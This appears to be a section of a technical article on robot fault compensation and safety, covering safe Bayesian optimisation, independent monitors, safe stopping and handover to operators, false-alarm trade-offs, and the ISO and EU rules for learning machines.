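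When a modern adaptive controller replaced the MH-96, it recovered from the same simulated failure. The paper concludes that with such a controller all of the programme's roughly 200 flights would have ended safely. The evidence doesn't support a claim that broad. The new controller's equations include a term for lost control effectiveness, so the test used a fault that the controller could represent exactly. The result is little evidence of how the controller would cope with false instrument readings or a pilot misled by his display.

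### Trials that allow for risk

Trial and error can itself damage the robot. Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues' planner penalises predicted collisions for this reason, but Intelligent Trial and Error has no equivalent penalty. It will test a gait that slams the robot into the ground if the predicted speed is high enough.

*Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* measured how often this happens. It simulated the iCub, a child-sized humanoid that cost about €250,000, crawling with a damaged shoulder, hip or elbow. A trial counted as unsafe if the forces at the robot's points of contact exceeded a set limit. In a typical run of Intelligent Trial and Error, about 29 of the 30 trials were unsafe, and so were the fastest gaits it found.

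The paper's alternative stores the expected contact force of each behaviour in the map alongside its speed. A second Gaussian process corrects the forces after each trial, just as the first corrects the speeds. The robot then chooses the behaviour with the highest score:

score = expected improvement × probability of staying within the limit

Suppose gait A has a predicted improvement of 0.10 metres per second and a 30% chance of being safe, and gait B has a predicted improvement of 0.05 metres per second and a 90% chance. Multiplying the improvement by the chance of safety gives 0.030 for A and 0.045 for B, so the robot tries B.

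With the constrained search, the median number of unsafe trials fell below 10 out of 30 for three of the four damage conditions, and to 14 for the other. A version that treated speed and force as separate goals had more than 22 unsafe trials. The constrained search also found faster safe gaits, although for one type of damage the difference could have been due to chance.

Ten unsafe trials are still a lot for a fragile machine. They happen partly because the formula accepts a higher risk in return for a higher reward. If gait A's predicted reward were 0.20 instead of 0.10, its score would rise to 0.060, and the robot would choose it despite a 70% chance of breaking the limit. A designer could instead reject every gait with less than a 95% chance of being safe. Even then, ten independent trials at 95% would have a 40% chance of including at least one unsafe one. The stored forces also come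 from an intact robot, so the first few probabilities may be badly wrong.

The way a method handles uncertainty also affects which gait the robot tries. In the persistent-profile paper, the comparison method adds 1.5 standard deviations to each prediction, while the paper's own method subtracts 0.5 on the first trial and 0.35 afterwards. If one gait has a predicted quality of 0.45 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and another has 0.40 with 0.05, the comparison method scores them 0.90 and 0.48, so the robot tries the first. On the first trial, the paper's method scores them 0.30 and 0.38, so the robot tries the second. In the paper's development tests, this caution contributed most clearly to the gains, but it does not formally guarantee safety.

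### Guarantees and the faults that break them

Some safe-learning methods offer a mathematical guarantee of safety. In safe Bayesian optimisation, the robot starts from settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if even a pessimistic prediction stays within the limit. The guarantee depends on how smoothly the outcome changes with the setting.

For example, suppose a gait tilts the body by 10 degrees, the limit is 30, and each extra centimetre of step length changes the tilt by at most 5 degrees. This proves that steps up to 4 cm longer are safe. But if a cracked leg gives way when the step is 2 cm longer, the tilt jumps past 30 degrees. The proof's logic is correct, but its smoothness assumption, the 5-degree bound, holds only for the intact leg.

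SafeOpt, a well-known method of this type, needs a set of safe settings to start from, but the safety-aware crawling paper points out that these are hard to identify after unknown damage. A gait that was safe before the damage may now break the leg.

*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. One pursues the task, and the other takes over in states where a network predicts that a safety violation is likely. The network and the recovery policy learn from data collected beforehand, so the robot doesn't have to discover the dangerous states during the task. In one simulated test, the robot avoided toppling the blocks around a red block by nudging the red one away from them before grasping it. Separating safety from the task makes each easier to train. After a hardware fault, though, both the network and the recovery policy can be wrong, because the network's predictions are for the undamaged robot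 and the recovery policy may rely on the motor that has just failed.

A guarantee can still hold under some faults if designers make it cover a range of damage. If the joint controller described earlier never uses a health estimate below 0.3, whatever the estimator reports, its gain can't exceed 1.67. The error then shrinks at every step for any true health above 0 and up to 1, so no misdiagnosis within that range can destabilise the joint. But this limit slows the response when the joint really is weak. At a true health of 0.1, each step removes 17% of the error instead of half.

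The guarantee covers every degree of weakness but not a reversed wire, which makes the true health −1 and can be repaired only by a change of sign. At an estimate of 0.3, each step multiplies the error by 2.7. Even the ordinary gain for a healthy joint would multiply it by 1.5.

### Limits and monitors outside the learned controller

Because no model covers every fault, designers can add limits that apply regardless of what the policy or the health estimator outputs. A motor drive can cap its own torque, and a separate safety computer can cut power if a joint moves too fast. A cap on force reduces the harm from a collision even if its cause is unknown.

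Such caps limit an oscillation but do not stop it. The joint with the 2-degree command limit kept swinging at full effort, and the X-15-3 broke up while its control surfaces moved at their maximum rate. A rate limit can make an oscillation worse, because the actuator lags behind its commands and corrections arrive late. Caps are also hard to set for a walking robot, because a torque low enough to be harmless to a bystander may be too low for the robot to recover from a stumble.

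A monitor can correct a mistaken compensation by checking its results. In the example, it could reset the estimated health to 1 whenever the error changes sign four times in a row without shrinking. This would end the oscillation even if nobody knew that the encoder had failed.

The monitor must use a different sensor from the one that gave the controller wrong readings. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous faults. If their misses are independent, only 1% of dangerous faults get past both. But if half of each monitor's misses come from failures of a shared encoder, at least 5% get past both, and a third monitor on the same encoder would barely help.

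An independent warning helps only if it leads to action. One minute into the X-15-3's flight, a ground controller noticed that the altitude and speed sent from the aircraft had begun to differ from the radar measurements. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when it had clear signs of malfunction. A monitor's designer therefore has to decide in advance what each alarm will trigger.

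Returning to full effort gradually gives the robot a chance to detect a wrong estimate. Suppose the estimator reports a health of 0.25 for the healthy joint. The controller first applies only part of the correction, using the gain for a health of 0.7. If the joint's health were really 0.25, 82% of the error should remain after one step. The camera shows only 29% remaining, so the joint is evidently much stronger than estimated. The gain used for this step is still safe, whereas the full correction would have made the joint oscillate.

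NASA adopted a related design for its Space Launch System rocket. A conventional controller with fixed gains steers the rocket, and an adaptive part increases the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and reduces it when unwanted oscillation appears. In 2013 NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 aircraft over more than 100 simulated launch trajectories. Those tests covered extreme conditions that the engineers had chosen, so they do not show how the design would handle a failure that nobody had anticipated.

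### Stopping safely

For an industrial arm bolted to the floor, stopping is often the safest response. Many arms have brakes that spring shut when the power fails, so the joints hold their positions without software. But cutting power isn't always safe even for an arm, which may drop a heavy part that its electric gripper was holding or keep a person pinned against a table.

Machinery engineers distinguish three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. The right choice depends on what the robot does without power.

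A walking robot collapses without power. If Kyon's joints go limp while it is standing, its 68 kg body drops on whatever is underneath. Freezing the joints mid-stride doesn't prevent a fall either. If the robot is modelled as a rigid body balanced on two feet, with its centre of mass half a metre above the ground, an uncorrected lean of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about 0.7 seconds. The robot therefore has to put its other feet down and lower its body before it cuts the power.

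A drone has even less choice, because if its motors stop at a height of 10 metres, it hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. Its fallback is to descend under control, away from people, using whichever rotors still work.

These fallbacks need working actuators, so a fault that stops the task can also disable the fallback. A routine for lying down that bends all four knees together will tip a robot with one locked knee. Designers could store several routines, such as one that kneels to the left and another to the right, and test each under every fault class. The robot also needs a routine that requires as little diagnosis as possible, such as widening its stance and sinking slowly while monitoring its tilt. Gravina and colleagues describe reaching a safe state as the least a faulty robot should manage, but leave combined policies for walking and fall recovery to future work.

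The persistent-profile method has no such fallback. It stops searching after two failed tests in a row or when its best gait so far performs poorly. The robot then keeps walking with that gait, even if lying down would be safer.

### Handing over to a person

A person can recognise a broken leg even if no classifier has a category for it, but may not have time to respond. With the toppling robot above, an operator has 0.7 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act. A walking robot or drone can therefore hand over control only after a fallback has stabilised the situation.

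A handover can go wrong even with more time, as it did on the X-15-3. Adams switched to a separate stick for direct control 56 seconds before he reported the spin. He should have disengaged the MH-96 at the same time, but the evidence suggests he forgot. Barshi and colleagues believe disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle. NASA also criticises the instrument panel for not showing clearly which mode a critical display was in.

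Switching a robot to manual control should automatically disable its compensation for damage, or at least show the operator that the compensation is still active. Otherwise the operator may push the joystick slightly without knowing that a joint with an estimated health of 0.2 will receive five times the command. The display should also show raw measurements from more than one sensor, so that the operator doesn't have to rely on the robot's estimate of its damage, which may be wrong.

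Successful compensation makes handover harder because it hides the fault as the fault grows. As a motor weakens to 40% of its full strength, the robot's gait may not change until the controller reaches its torque limit. The operator then takes over a robot with no strength in reserve. A warning when compensation passes some level, say 30%, would give the operator time to end the task while the robot still walks well.

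### The cost of stopping too often

Every unnecessary stop interrupts the work, and a walking robot can fall as it lowers itself to the ground. A monitor that stops the robot too readily can therefore cause more falls than it prevents.

Imagine a hundred walking robots that each work 16 hours a day, for a daily total of 1,600 robot-hours. A dangerous fault occurs once every 1,000 robot-hours, and half of these faults cause a fall if the robot carries on, so without a monitor there are 0.8 falls a day. Suppose a monitor catches every fault and makes the robot lie down, and one in 200 attempts to lie down ends in a fall.

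| Average time between false alarms | False stops per day | Falls per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 41 hours | 39 | 0.2 |
| 10 hours | 160 | 0.8 |
| 4 hours | 400 | 2.0 |

A monitor that raises a false alarm every 41 hours prevents three quarters of the falls. One that raises a false alarm every 10 hours makes no difference, and one that does so every 4 hours would make the fleet less safe than having no monitor. If each stop also takes ten minutes of a technician's time, even the best of the three monitors takes up six and a half hours of technician time a day.

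Responding in stages makes false alarms less disruptive. At the first sign of trouble, the robot can halve its speed, which cuts its kinetic energy to a quarter, and keep further away from people while it collects more readings. It lies down only if the evidence grows stronger. A false alarm then usually just slows the robot for a few seconds. This works for faults that develop gradually, but not for a knee that fails in mid-stride.

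Not adapting to a fault is also risky. NASA cites a review of launch vehicles from 1990 to 2002, which found that better guidance and control might have mitigated more than 40% of the failures that began with some other malfunction. A rocket in flight can't stop, so it will be lost if it doesn't compensate for the fault.

### Standards and law

Robot safety standards developed around machines that can stop. The International Organization for Standardization's basic standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1 (ISO, 2025), sets requirements for safe design, risk reduction and information for users. It treats the robot as an incomplete machine because the danger also depends on the robot's tools and surroundings. It doesn't cover consumer products or robots in places open to the public.

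It also leaves out the risks of a robot that moves around. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO notes that the rules for driverless industrial trucks exclude machines that must balance actively, and that ISO 13482, the service robot standard, doesn't cover industrial sites. Companies were already using balancing robots at the time.

The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap for industrial robots that balance on legs, wheels or anything else. In June 2026 ISO still listed it as a committee draft, with more rounds of comment and voting to come. A European version has been in preparation since January 2026. According to DIN, the German standards body, it won't cover hazards from nuclear sites, underground work, explosive atmospheres or extreme climates. Those are some of the places where a person can't easily reach a broken robot and it most needs to recover by itself.

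The EU Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and, according to its text, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires that a hardware fault or logic error in a control system not lead to a hazardous situation. Machines whose behaviour develops through learning must stay within their defined task and space of movement, and people must be able to correct them at all times. An independent body must assess safety components that rely on such learning.

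One provision requires manufacturers to fix the limits of the safety functions in their risk assessment, and forbids the machine to alter them during learning if that could create a hazard. This prevents a robot with a wrong health estimate from relaxing its own limits, but doesn't make those limits right for a damaged body. The robot whose stopping distance doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 metres would comply and still hit someone, unless the manufacturer had calculated the distance for the weakest brakes the robot is allowed to walk with. An intact robot would then always start braking at 0.5 metres, and work more slowly around people than it needs to.
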